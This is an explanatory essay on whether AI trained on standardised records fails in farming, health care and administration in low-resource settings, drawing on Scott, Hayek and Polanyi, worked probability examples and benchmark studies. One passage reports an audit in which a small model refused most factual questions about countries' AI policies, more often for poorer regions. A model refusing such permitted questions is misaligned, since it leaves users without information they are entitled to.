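# AI trained on standardised records in farming, health care and administration that depend on local knowledge

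## Legibility, local knowledge and the claim about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from examples that people have recorded, such as text, photographs, sensor readings and database entries. Most of this material comes from rich countries. Training adjusts a model's internal settings until its outputs fit the patterns in the examples. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Other models estimate a number or choose a category.

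Governments, charities and companies now offer such models to farmers, health workers and officials in low-resource settings, which are places short of trained staff, equipment, money or records. Work there depends heavily on local knowledge, such as which corner of a field floods, which households eat together and which dispensary has run out of a drug. Hardly anyone has had a reason to record it. It seems to follow that models will fail systematically in these places. This worry is older than the technology. Its best-known source is the 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott asked why large government schemes to improve people's lives so often went wrong.

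### Scientific forestry

Scott's central term is legibility. Officials who will never visit a place need descriptions that mean the same thing everywhere, so they simplify people, land and work into standard categories that they can count from a distance. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), a short version of the argument written for Cato Unbound, begins with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Four other towns have their own roads to Durham, and people there also call theirs the Durham Road. Each name gives residents the information they most want. But an ambulance dispatcher sending help to a crash on "the Durham Road" has to find the right one, and for that purpose the state's label, Route 77, is much better.

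Scott's main example is forestry in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much revenue the princes' forests could bring in each year. Foresters chose representative sections, defined five size classes of tree, estimated the timber in a standard tree of each class by treating it as a cone, and counted the trees in each class. They multiplied each count by its standard volume and added the results to calculate the stock of timber. With assumptions about growth, they could also calculate the largest harvest the forest could sustain.

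The tables worked well for estimating revenue, but they left out nearly everything else. Villagers used leaves for fodder and thatch, twigs for bedding and kindling, and bark and roots for medicine and tanning. The tables recorded none of this, nor the shrubs, mosses, insects and birds.

After measuring the forest narrowly, the foresters replanted it to suit their measurements, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows. Work crews could follow a few simple rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform girth. For nearly a century, by Scott's account, the new forest gave steady yields at low cost, and German forestry became the world standard. Then growth fell steeply. The old forest's undergrowth, dead wood and litter had supported the animals and plants that build soil, and the planted trees had been using up the soil it left behind. A stand of one species and one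 age was also far more vulnerable to disease and storms. Foresters ended up buying fertiliser and pesticides and trying to reintroduce the missing animals.

Judged by timber yield, the scheme would have looked like a triumph in its first decades, because nobody was counting the things that were lost. This is the part of the story most relevant to AI, because developers usually score a model against the same kind of record it learned from.

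The scale of the failure is open to dispute, however. Spruce still covers 2.3 million hectares of Germany, second only to pine, according to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025). Stocks fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022, to just over a billion cubic metres, and Timber-Online expects them to halve from 2050. No 18th-century forester could have planned for climate change, which set off the recent dieback. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a report in *Science* by the journalist Gabriel Popkin, who visited a couple whose hillside of neatly arranged spruce had turned to bramble in four years. The method still supplies an industry after more than two centuries, so it was hardly a plain blunder. It did well under the conditions its designers assumed and badly when those conditions changed. Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent problem distribution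 shift, which is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets in use.

Measurement can also change what people do. France once taxed houses by their windows and doors, because an assessor could count them from outside and their number was a good guide to the size of the building. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century. The formula behind Kenya's health insurance premiums similarly uses visible traits of a household to estimate its income.

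### Metis and the four conditions

Scott calls the knowledge that such schemes push aside metis, a Greek term for practical skill gained by experience in one setting. He contrasts it with general technical rules, which hold anywhere and can be set down in a textbook. A ship's captain crosses the ocean by general rules of navigation, then hands over near the harbour to a local pilot, who knows that port's sandbars, currents and traffic but would be much less use in the next port along the coast. Scott argues that large schemes need both kinds of knowledge. In a passage Horning quotes in *The slovenly wilderness*, Scott writes that neither production nor social life can run "by formulas alone", because people on the ground always have to fill the gaps.

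Nor did he think that legibility by itself leads to disaster. Grilo's *Book Review* (2024), a repost of a 2017 review by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, lists the four conditions that Scott says must come together:

- officials who want to make the population and its territory more legible;
- a "high modernist" ideology, which is Scott's name for excessive confidence that experts can redesign society from a plan;
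- an authoritarian state, able to force the plan through;
- a civil society too weak to resist it.

Soviet collective farming and Tanzania's compulsory resettlement of farmers into planned villages both met all four conditions. Where the last two are absent, people hurt by a scheme can complain, vote or quietly ignore it, and officials have some chance of noticing the mistake.

The conditions distinguish fairly well between uses of AI that people can refuse and uses they cannot. A farmer can ignore poor advice from a chatbot, and the company selling it cannot force anyone to follow it, but a household cannot ignore a formula that sets its insurance premium. Horning cites the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who argues that automated systems impose "abridged maps" of the world and do particular harm when the people most affected cannot challenge them. On that view, being able to appeal matters as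 much as accuracy. Scott himself extended the argument to large companies, which he thought simplify at least as drastically as states, except that their simplifications have to be profitable.

### Knowledge nobody has collected and knowledge nobody can state

"Local knowledge" covers two quite different things, and arguments about AI often run them together.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described useful knowledge that is not scientific because it concerns "particular circumstances of time and place" rather than general rules. His examples are commercial. A shipper earns a living by filling cargo vessels that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next month, and an arbitrageur knows that a commodity costs more in one town than in another. These facts are not hard to put into words, but they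 are scattered among many people and soon go out of date.

Hayek held that this knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". To produce a statistic, someone has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a given decision. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". He also recognised that the man on the spot knows too little about conditions elsewhere, a problem that admirers of local knowledge tend to overlook. In Hayek's account, prices supply the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new industry has started buying.

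Scott's book clearly owes a debt to this tradition. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, told economists that they would recognise in it the last stage of the Austrian school's long struggle against central planning. Scott's argument differs from the Austrian one in one substantive way, because his planners respond to a lack of information by reshaping society until they can know it. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) points this out in *Letters Department* and adds that the planners often succeed for their own administrative purposes.

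Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described the second kind of knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", an idea he put in its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Someone who rides a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance. The obstacle is the structure of the skill, not distance or cost. A cyclist relies on many small sensations while attending to the road ahead. Polanyi argued that people can report what they attend to but are unsure or wholly ignorant of what they merely rely on, and that if they turn their full attention to one of those particulars, it loses its meaning.

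What anyone building an AI system should do next depends on this difference. If the missing knowledge is of Hayek's kind, somebody can get it by asking. In the review that Grilo reposted, Alexander writes that some psychiatric patients become agitated on sedatives or drowsy on stimulants, contrary to the guidelines, and that they know this and will usually tell a doctor who asks. Modern databases also weaken Hayek's complaint about statistics, because they can store each case separately instead of only a total. A model could in principle receive the half-empty ship as a single entry.

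The AI would have to keep receiving such entries, though. In a 1952 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek says that nobody can formulate a merchant's knowledge in general propositions or acquire it "once and for all". Even a careful survey of local prices may be wrong by the next market day. Hayek also allows that part of what a merchant has is a technique for finding things out, which is close to a skill.

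Asking people questions is of limited use for collecting tacit knowledge. A farmer who judges by touch whether soil is ready for planting may be unable to fill in a box headed "soil condition" in a way that would help a stranger. Examples might still convey what the farmer cannot describe, though Horning reports and rejects AI developers' claim that tacit knowledge can be "compelled to speak itself". We can safely say only that people could collect the first kind of knowledge if someone paid for the work, and that perhaps they could not collect tacit knowledge.

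### What the critics say

Paul Seabright, an economist, reviewed *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books in 1999 and found that it mixed two arguments. He found compelling the argument that planners believed whatever looked neat and comprehensible must also work well for people, a habit he called an "aestheticising vice". He was much less convinced by the broader suggestion that textbook knowledge is inferior to experience. He opened with a vineyard in the Languedoc whose owners, a couple with no background in wine, followed the advice of two professors about site, vines and method. Their wine earned comparison with the great growths of Bordeaux, though Seabright remarked that people who hear the story always expect it to end in ruin. One vineyard, chosen to make his point, proves little, but his remark about listeners is harder to dismiss. People enjoy stories in which experts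 fail, so such stories circulate more than the frequency of those failures warrants, and any list of AI failures in villages will have the same bias.

The Green Revolution is a far bigger counterexample. From the mid-20th century, plant breeders produced short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, and farmers across Asia and Latin America adopted them. This general knowledge from research stations raised harvests in places the breeders had never seen. According to Alexander, Scott concedes that it saved millions of lives. Alexander also counts sanitation, stable units of measurement and even modern timber farms among Scott's concessions, and wonders how much of Scott's case still holds after them.

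A fair amount does, I would have to say on Scott's behalf, if one asks how the seeds succeeded.

They did best with fertiliser and a reliable water supply, so farmers who had neither gained much less. Alexander himself suggests that Western farming did well because farmers added new methods one at a time and saw how each worked, whereas Tanzania's planners imposed the whole package at once. He then gives a counterexample to that too, Japan's Meiji Restoration, which changed nearly everything quickly and succeeded.

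Local practice can also be wrong. Alexander compares Tanzanian farmers, who outproduced European colonists who used scientific methods, with parents who refuse vaccines in the belief that they cause autism. Both groups trusted their own judgement over that of outside experts, but only the farmers were right. An observer cannot tell in advance from the idea of metis alone whether local judgement is right in a given case.

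Being invisible to the state has its own dangers. The economist Brad DeLong made this point against Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), with a case from the late Roman Empire. Flavius Apion, a great landowner, kept armed men who beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian disapproved but could do little, partly because Apion also headed his bureaucracy. Scott grants a related risk, that an official with no independent source of information can be manipulated by whoever acts as local guide. People who want to add "community knowledge" to an AI system therefore have to ask whose knowledge they are getting.

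### The claim about AI and four explanations

Several writers have applied Scott's argument to computing. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* argues that software repeats the simplifications Scott described, faster and in more places, and that AI tools now produce the categories officials once drew up by hand. The result may be legible to a machine but not to the person nominally in charge. The essay also calls the older move towards written rules and systems "largely an improvement".

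This warning is reasonable but too general to test. A testable version has three parts. The first is that models trained mostly on standardised records make more errors, or more harmful ones, in low-resource settings than in the settings that produced the records. The second is that these errors are systematic, so they go in the same direction for the same kinds of people, fields or cases and do not average out. The third is that the errors happen because the records lack knowledge that good local decisions depend on. Evidence for the first two parts does not establish the third, because other causes can produce the same errors.

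Suppose a phone service recommends a dose of fertiliser to a maize grower, and the harvest is poor. Perhaps the developers had only a handful of soil tests from that district, although a laboratory has hundreds more on paper. Perhaps the lower half of the field floods in wet years, which the grower knows but no database records. Perhaps the dose was correct, but the fertiliser was sold only in sacks the grower could not afford. Or perhaps the rains failed, and the local extension officer, whose job is to advise farmers, would have recommended the same dose. Someone who sees only the poor harvest cannot tell these four cases apart, but each calls for a different remedy.

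| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The data exist but are scarce | Errors shrink steadily as developers add local examples of the kind they already use | The gap stays after they add plenty of local data, or the model does well with almost none |
| The knowledge was never recorded | Local people beat the model on real outcomes, and more data of the existing kind does not help, while answers to new questions do | Local people predict outcomes no better than the model does |
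| The advice is right but people cannot follow it | Experts who know the case approve the advice, and results improve once people get the money, drug or tool they lacked | People follow the advice fully and still do badly, or have the means and choose not to |
| There is no special failure | On comparable cases the model errs about as often as in rich settings, and does no worse than the help people would otherwise get | A gap remains after researchers match cases for difficulty and language |

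Scarcity is the most ordinary of the four explanations. Records become scarcer with distance from the office that keeps them. When the Florentine state surveyed its subjects in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, according to Scott's essay for Cato Unbound. A model may therefore do badly in remote places simply because its training data include few cases from them, and more of the same data would then fix the problem. Unrecorded knowledge instead requires a new question on the form, a conversation, or a decision left to someone who is there. If the knowledge is tacit, only the last of these may work.

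It is harder to distinguish unrecorded knowledge from advice that people cannot follow. A clinician who knows that the pharmacy is out of stock will name a second-best drug that the patient can get. If a model names the first-choice drug because it has no information about the pharmacy, it lacks the kind of fact Hayek described, one specific to a time and place, and one more question might have supplied it. If the patient cannot get any usable alternative, better information would not have helped, and the problem is supply. A practical test is to give the model the missing fact and see whether its answer improves.

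The last explanation involves two comparisons that people easily confuse. The first is between a model's performance in a poor district and its performance in a rich one, and it bears on whether Scott's argument carries over to AI. A health ministry deciding whether to switch the system on needs the second, which is between the model and the care, advice or decision that people in the poor district would get without it. A model can perform much worse in the poor district than in the rich one and still be better than the alternative there, if that alternative is an overworked nurse or no adviser at all.

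## What the training data leave out

Some basic probability helps to tell scarce data from knowledge that nobody recorded, and shows why adding data sometimes works and sometimes does not.

### Three kinds of gap

A model learns to estimate the probability of each possible answer, such as a diagnosis, from inputs such as a patient's age and symptoms. Training reduces the average error over all the recorded cases, and rare cases hardly affect that average. If one record in a thousand comes from a rural clinic, getting every rural case wrong would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the model's overall error rate.

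Language models have a similar weakness. As *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes, wealthy, English-speaking countries dominate their training text, so a question that mentions no country will tend to get an answer that suits one of those countries.

A model can make errors in a new place because the mix of cases, P(x), is different there, even though the probability of each outcome for given inputs, P(y | x), is the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The right diagnosis for a given set of inputs has not changed, but the training data included few inputs like those of the older patients, so the model has to extrapolate. Photographs unlike the training images cause problems for the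 same reason.

A model can also go wrong because the right answer for the same inputs differs between places, which means P(y | x) changes. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a researcher who regards a motorbike in Mumbai as a nuisance, whereas a villager who owns one is "the richest in town". A model trained on village records would overestimate the wealth of motorbike owners in Mumbai.

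Finally, a variable that decides the answer may be absent from the inputs altogether. Call it u. The model can then learn only an average over the possible values of u:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) × P(u | x), summed over all values of u

Suppose that 30% of plots flood, and that early-sown maize does well on 20% of those plots and on 90% of the plots that drain properly. If the model receives a soil test that carries no information about drainage, its best estimate of the chance that the maize will do well on any plot is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. That is 21 percentage points too low for a plot that drains and 49 points too high for one that floods.

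If the mix of cases in the training data differs from the mix where people will use the model, more data from that place will fix the problem. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), which deals with traffic signals, treats this problem as simply a lack of data points. Butler and colleagues write that the problem is "not a lack of data", but they mean that even a large dataset may not help if it comes from somewhere else, so the two positions are compatible. Local data will also help when the right answer for the same case differs between places, as long as the records include outcomes and the model can distinguish between places. If developers pool records from Mumbai and the villages without marking which is which, the model will produce a compromise that is wrong for both.

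The maize example is different because more records would not reduce its errors of 21 and 49 points. They would only narrow the uncertainty in the 69%, from about nine points either way with 100 records to about a tenth of a point with a million. Asking the grower one question about flooding would remove the errors.

In practice the gaps overlap. If 60% of plots flood in a second district, the average success rate there is 48%. The right answer for the same soil test then appears to have changed from 69% to 48%, although maize responds to flooding as it did in the first district. *When Shift Happens* (2025) makes the general point that when an unobserved variable has a different distribution in two places, the inputs, the answers and the relation between them can all change at once. Adding records from the second district would bring the model's estimate there down to 48% and reduce its average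 error, but the estimate would still be 42 points too low for plots that drain and 28 points too high for plots that flood. An improvement after developers add local data therefore does not prove that scarcity was the whole problem.

A variable missing from the data can be as ordinary as a smell. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote talk on software engineering, recalls a visit to a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The screens showed data from all over the plant but gave less control than the company expected. Experienced operators had caught problems early by walking around and noticing a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil, which they could not do from the control room. Shaw calls such knowledge tacit context, as opposed to implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other records. More years of readings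 from the same instruments would not have captured the whiff of oil, though a new sensor might have.

### A malaria calculation

In medicine, for example, identical symptoms can call for different answers. Suppose a symptom is three times as common among patients with malaria as among patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, seeing the symptom triples the odds of malaria. The two clinics below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

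| | Clinic where malaria is rare | Clinic where malaria is common |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with malaria | 1% | 40% |
| Odds before the symptom | 1 to 99 | 40 to 60 |
| Odds after the symptom | 3 to 99 | 120 to 60 |
| Probability after the symptom | 3/102, about 3% | 120/180, about 67% |

The symptom is equally strong evidence in both clinics, and only the starting rate of malaria differs. A model trained on data from the first clinic and given only symptoms will estimate a 3% chance of malaria in the second, where two out of three patients with the symptom have it. Staff who relied on the model would send many sick people home untreated. A model trained on data from the second clinic would estimate a 67% chance in the first, and staff there would treat patients for malaria when 97% of them had something else.

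Butler and colleagues describe a type of shift in which disease rates differ between hospitals but the symptoms of each disease look the same. This shift is unusually easy to correct, because anyone who knows the local rate can replace the old starting odds with the new ones without retraining the model.

Adjusting a model for the local malaria rate works only if symptoms are linked to infection in the same way where the model is used as where its training data were collected, and they may not be. Where malaria is very common, many adults carry the parasite without feeling ill, so fever may be a less reliable sign of infection. In that case developers need local records that link symptoms to test results, not just the local malaria rate.

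### What the location can and cannot repair

An obvious remedy is to tell the model where the patient is. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight AI systems in use across seven countries and distinguishes two ways to adapt such systems. Developers can train the model further on local data, which changes its internal settings, or they can leave the settings alone and add information to the prompt, the text the model receives with each question.

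Naming a district in the prompt lets a language model use whatever its training text contained about that district. This may well include the usual malaria rate, the months of the rainy season and the national treatment guideline, which all change slowly and are written down. If the training text contained almost nothing about the district, naming it will barely help, and developers will have to supply a document about the district or retrain the model.

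Even detailed records of a place do not show what has changed there this week. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's fever patients have malaria, averaged over the year, and that a certain symptom triples the odds. A patient with the symptom then has a 25% probability of malaria. But if an outbreak that began on Monday has raised this week's rate to 40%, the correct probability is 67%. A nurse who has seen eight of the last 20 malaria tests come back positive has a fair idea of the current rate, but the model cannot use that information unless somebody enters it. This is what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A box on the form for recent test results would capture it, provided staff kept filling it in.

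A location can also prejudice a model's answer. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes an experiment in which Manvi and colleagues identified places to language models only by their coordinates and their distances from ten nearby landmarks, then asked for scores on qualities such as attractiveness and likeability. The models gave higher scores to places in richer countries.

### Exam questions from African medical schools

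In medicine, the most detailed measurement of the skew comes from *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a set of 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries, most of them African. Contributors had to use African sources and could not copy American exam-preparation material. About 3,900 of the questions are multiple-choice questions from experts, and another 10,000 are questions a member of the public might ask a doctor. The researchers tested 30 language models and compared the results with those on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

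GPT-4o, the best performer, answered 79.3% of the African expert questions correctly, compared with 88.1% of the American set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7% and 83.3% respectively. But eight of the 29 models with scores on both sets did better on the African questions, including Gemini Pro and two of the three Gemma 2 models.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the question sets that are unrelated to Africa. The American questions had been public for several years, so some may have been in the models' training data, whereas Olatunji and colleagues say that the African questions were new to every GPT model they tested. The mix of subjects also matters, because models were weaker in paediatrics, obstetrics, pathology and infectious disease than in fields such as kidney medicine, and the African set has many questions on childbirth and children. The subject mix probably also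 explains why GPT-4o scored 85% on questions from Malawi but only 70% on those from South Africa, a far richer country, since all 54 of the South African expert questions were about paediatrics.

Two further results are evidence against the idea that local content causes the models' failures. Questions that named an African place were easier than the expert questions, perhaps because trainees wrote most of them. And when clinicians rated answers without knowing their source, GPT-4o did no worse on questions that the raters thought needed some African expertise. Its average score for correctness was 4.76 out of 5 on those questions, compared with 4.72 across all the multiple-choice answers they rated. The average for human answers was slightly lower on those questions, at 4.59 compared with 4.63 overall. Raters saw some possibility of harm in 5.4% of the human answers to those questions and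 0.8% of GPT-4o's.

Newer models score higher, but the figures are uncertain. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash 88% on AfriMed-QA and Gemini 3 Pro 76%, against 94.3% and 95.1% on MedQA. Every AfriMed-QA score in the report is a multiple of four, which suggests a test of only about 25 questions. If so, the 12-point gap between the two Gemini models amounts to three questions. MedQA, the American test, has become too easy to be informative. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public ranking, no longer takes new models because scores have bunched at the top, with the leader at 96.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AfriMed-QA* page still lists the African set as unsaturated, meaning that models can still improve on it.

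Exam questions also test only recorded knowledge, because whoever writes one must already know the answer and be able to defend it. They can show that African medical knowledge is scarce in the training data, but they can hardly show what happens when the deciding fact is one that nobody has written down. Researchers have used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of cases, in Rwanda and Kenya, and these come somewhat closer to the work of a clinic.

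### Tests of geographic bias

Outside medicine, tests of what models know about different parts of the world give mixed results. *ListQA* (2026) measured how well models could produce factual lists from Wikipedia content and grouped the scores by continent. Scores were lowest for Africa and Asia in every model family and at every model size. The ranking did not follow wealth closely, since South America had the highest scores outside the United States for most models.

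*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found the opposite of its hypothesis. On questions that combined times and places, the open model Llama3-70B did best when the question involved an African country, and scores showed no clear pattern by income. Most African countries keep the same clock time all year, which may make questions of this type easier. Whatever the reason, a model's accuracy about a continent can vary widely with the type of fact.

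Models sometimes fail by declining to answer. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) tested Llama-3 8B, a small and by now old model, with questions about countries' AI policies and capacities. The model gave a factual answer to only 11.4% of them, and declined more often when the question concerned sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America or the Pacific islands. The audit did not check whether the factual answers were true. A refusal is frustrating, but it shows the user that the model has failed, unlike a confident answer that fits some other country.

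Other tests grouped under "geographic bias" measure preference rather than error. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 neutral prompts that forced a choice between regions, even where the prompt stated that the options were equivalent, and scored each model by how often it picked a region without reason. Scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 down to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so developers can evidently reduce the problem. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models associated Western industrialised countries with credibility and resilience, and Africa and parts of Asia with negative qualities. The pattern was much the same in English, Russian and Chinese. On questions about breaches of international law, however, the models were harshest on powerful states, Western or not.

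Such attitudes could do harm if a model ranks loan applicants or job candidates, but they are weak evidence about whether it will give a Malawian farmer the wrong planting date.

### People and events missing from Indian records

All these tests compare a model's answers with facts that somebody has already compiled. To learn who is missing from the records, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, each with 10 to 30 years of experience working with marginalised communities in India or on social justice. They also reviewed news reports and policy documents on the country's AI projects.

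The largest omission was people who were not online. At the time, half of India's population had no internet access, mainly women, rural communities and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples. Any dataset built from phone or web activity leaves most of them out. The interviewees also thought that developers chose problems according to where the money was. One complained that AI developers prioritised heart disease and cancer over tuberculosis, a disease of the poor.

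The data misrepresent many of the people they include. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of a household often answers on behalf of the women, and the interviewer enters his answers as theirs. Auto-rickshaw drivers cancel a booking in the ride-hailing app and then carry the passenger anyway for cash, so the database records a completed trip as cancelled. Some women take out loans in a male relative's name because they expect the scoring system to favour men, and when they repay in full, the good record counts as his. Safety apps depend on users to mark dangerous streets, and interviewees worried that middle-class users were marking districts as dangerous where Muslims, slum residents or Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) live.

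More data of the same kind would make these errors worse in one respect, because a model trained on a million false cancellations will estimate the false rate very precisely. The remedy is to collect the records differently, for example by interviewing the women themselves.

The researchers interviewed experts chosen for their knowledge of exclusion, so the interviews show how records go wrong but not how often. The researchers also did not measure how much any of these distortions changed a particular model's decisions.

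### Teachers in Sierra Leone

Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* that AI can be quite useful in a country like Sierra Leone, even though local data are scarce. They point out that the alternative for most people who need information is a web search, which depends at least as heavily on local content.

Researchers studied a chatbot that teachers could message on WhatsApp, and analysed 40,350 queries from 469 teachers over 17 months. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to take into account that classrooms might have few resources. The researchers then submitted a random eighth of the queries that opened a conversation to google.com.sl, the Sierra Leonean version of Google. They used internet addresses in Freetown and a browser that imitated a common local phone, to see the results a teacher there would see.

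Only 2.2% of the top five search results came from Sierra Leonean web addresses, and 86% came from American ones. The American figure is rather crude, because it includes every .com and .org address, and anyone in Freetown can register one. Most of the local results came from the education ministry, whose lesson plans and syllabuses were nearly all PDF files laid out for printing, some over a hundred pages long. Loading an average search result used about 2,500 kilobytes of data, while a chatbot reply used less than one. By 2024, a thousand replies cost $0.30, including the computing, while the mobile data for a thousand web pages cost $2.41.

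The researchers recruited 25 teachers online from around the world to compare the quality of the chatbot's answers with that of web pages. Each teacher rated ten responses without knowing which source they came from. On five-point scales, the chatbot's answers scored 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 higher for helpfulness. The teachers found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web results.

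Björkegren and colleagues attribute the advantage to AI's ability to "interpolate" between existing pieces of content. A search engine can return only existing pages, as written, so it cannot find a fractions lesson for a class of 42 children without textbooks unless somebody has published one. A language model has learned from many texts about fractions and some about poorly equipped schools, and it can combine them. Teachers also asked for stories set in Sierra Leone with particular characters and morals, which did not exist on the web. On this argument, a model gets more value out of scarce local data than a search engine does, though scarcity limits both.

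The argument is plausible, and it fits most of what the teachers wanted. About 69% of their conversations asked for facts or explanations of concepts, and a topic such as fractions is the same in Sierra Leone as elsewhere. The quality ratings are much weaker evidence of local accuracy, because the raters did not have to know Sierra Leone. To protect confidentiality, the researchers also removed three queries that named people, places or organisations there. The comparison somewhat favoured the chatbot too, because it set a complete answer against the text of a single search result, whereas someone searching would normally look at several. However, GPT-3.5 was already old by the end of the study, and the researchers reasonably treat their results as a lower bound on what AI could do for these teachers. They add that the teachers worked in English, the language in which models perform best.

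Interpolation works when the missing answer lies between things people have already written down, so it doesn't work for news. *Web search in Latin America* found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. This makes little difference to a lesson on fractions, but it could matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether cholera has reached the next town.

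## Speech, translation and photographs from the field

A model can fail on a question that its training data covered well if the input it receives is wrong or unclear. A farmer may name her crop and the software write down a different word, or a nurse's photograph of a diseased eye may be too dark for the model to grade. To an outsider, these failures look much like a lack of local knowledge, even though someone on the spot had the deciding fact and tried to pass it on.

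### A question about beans

Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five prototype services that gave farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They follow an imaginary call from a woman who grows beans in Embu County, Kenya, where the rains are late. She rings the service and asks in Swahili when she should plant. Several pieces of software then work in turn:

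1. A speech recognition model converts the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model converts the Swahili text into English.
3. Another program classifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast from an outside provider.
4. A large language model receives the question and the forecast, finds the relevant passages in a collection of manuals and planting calendars, and writes an answer in English.
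5. The translation model converts the answer into Swahili.
6. A speech synthesis model reads it aloud, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

The system translates into English because most good, up-to-date farming manuals exist only in that language. Looking up passages before answering, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets developers control which documents the model uses.

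If the first step gets the crop wrong, the farmer will get a useless answer even if every later step works properly. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*. Speech recognition turned this into *machchharon*, which the translation model rendered as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. The Hindi word for paddy, or rice in the field, can be spelled *dhaan* or *dhan*, and two of the best translation models read some spellings as a word for money. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, point out that a language model responds fluently to whatever text it receives, so the farmer can't tell from the answer that the system got the question wrong.

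### How the errors compound

Suppose that speech recognition preserves the meaning of 90% of questions, translation into English 95%, retrieval and answering together 90%, and translation back 95%. Leave synthetic speech out of the count. If failures at each stage are independent of one another, the share of calls that come through intact is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.73

So 27% of callers get a wrong or garbled answer, although no stage fails more than one time in ten.

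Assuming that the stages fail independently is convenient but probably wrong, since a mumbled question containing an unusual word may cause trouble at every stage. The assumption matters less than one might expect, though. If all the failures fell on the same callers, 90% of calls would still succeed, and if no caller had more than one failure, 70% would. The figure that assumes independence is close to the bottom of that range.

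A more serious problem is that developers usually test each stage separately on clean input, whereas in use each stage receives whatever the previous one produced. Collis and colleagues give an example from Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. Three organisations collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and, after checking 76 hours of it, trained the best Gikuyu speech recognition model then available. When they connected it to a translation model, the results were much worse. The cause was probably a small mark over some of the letters u and i, which different models write in different ways. Native speakers can cope with the variation, but the translation models gave substantially different translations depending on which mark they received. If translation preserved the meaning of only 60% of the transcripts it received, the 73% in the calculation would fall to 46%.

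The calculation also suggests that using fewer stages would help. Recent language models can work directly in Swahili or Hindi, and removing both translation steps would raise the share of intact calls from 73% to 81%. To gain as much from better speech recognition alone, developers would have to raise its success rate from 90% to 99.7%. Fewer stages would also save time. One of the five teams cut its average delay by a factor of 25, but callers still waited almost ten seconds. Language models remain poor in the languages with the least digital text, so removing translation is least practical for the farmers who are hardest to reach.

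### How much of the speech gets through

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test for African languages, ran 52 openly available models on nearly 200,000 recordings in 39 languages. The two most accurate models had median error rates of 32% and 34%, or about one word in three. Error rates jumped from 52% for the eleventh-ranked model to 96% for the twelfth. Nineteen of the 52 models were trained only on English, and a team that picked a well-known model without testing it could easily end up with one that is useless.

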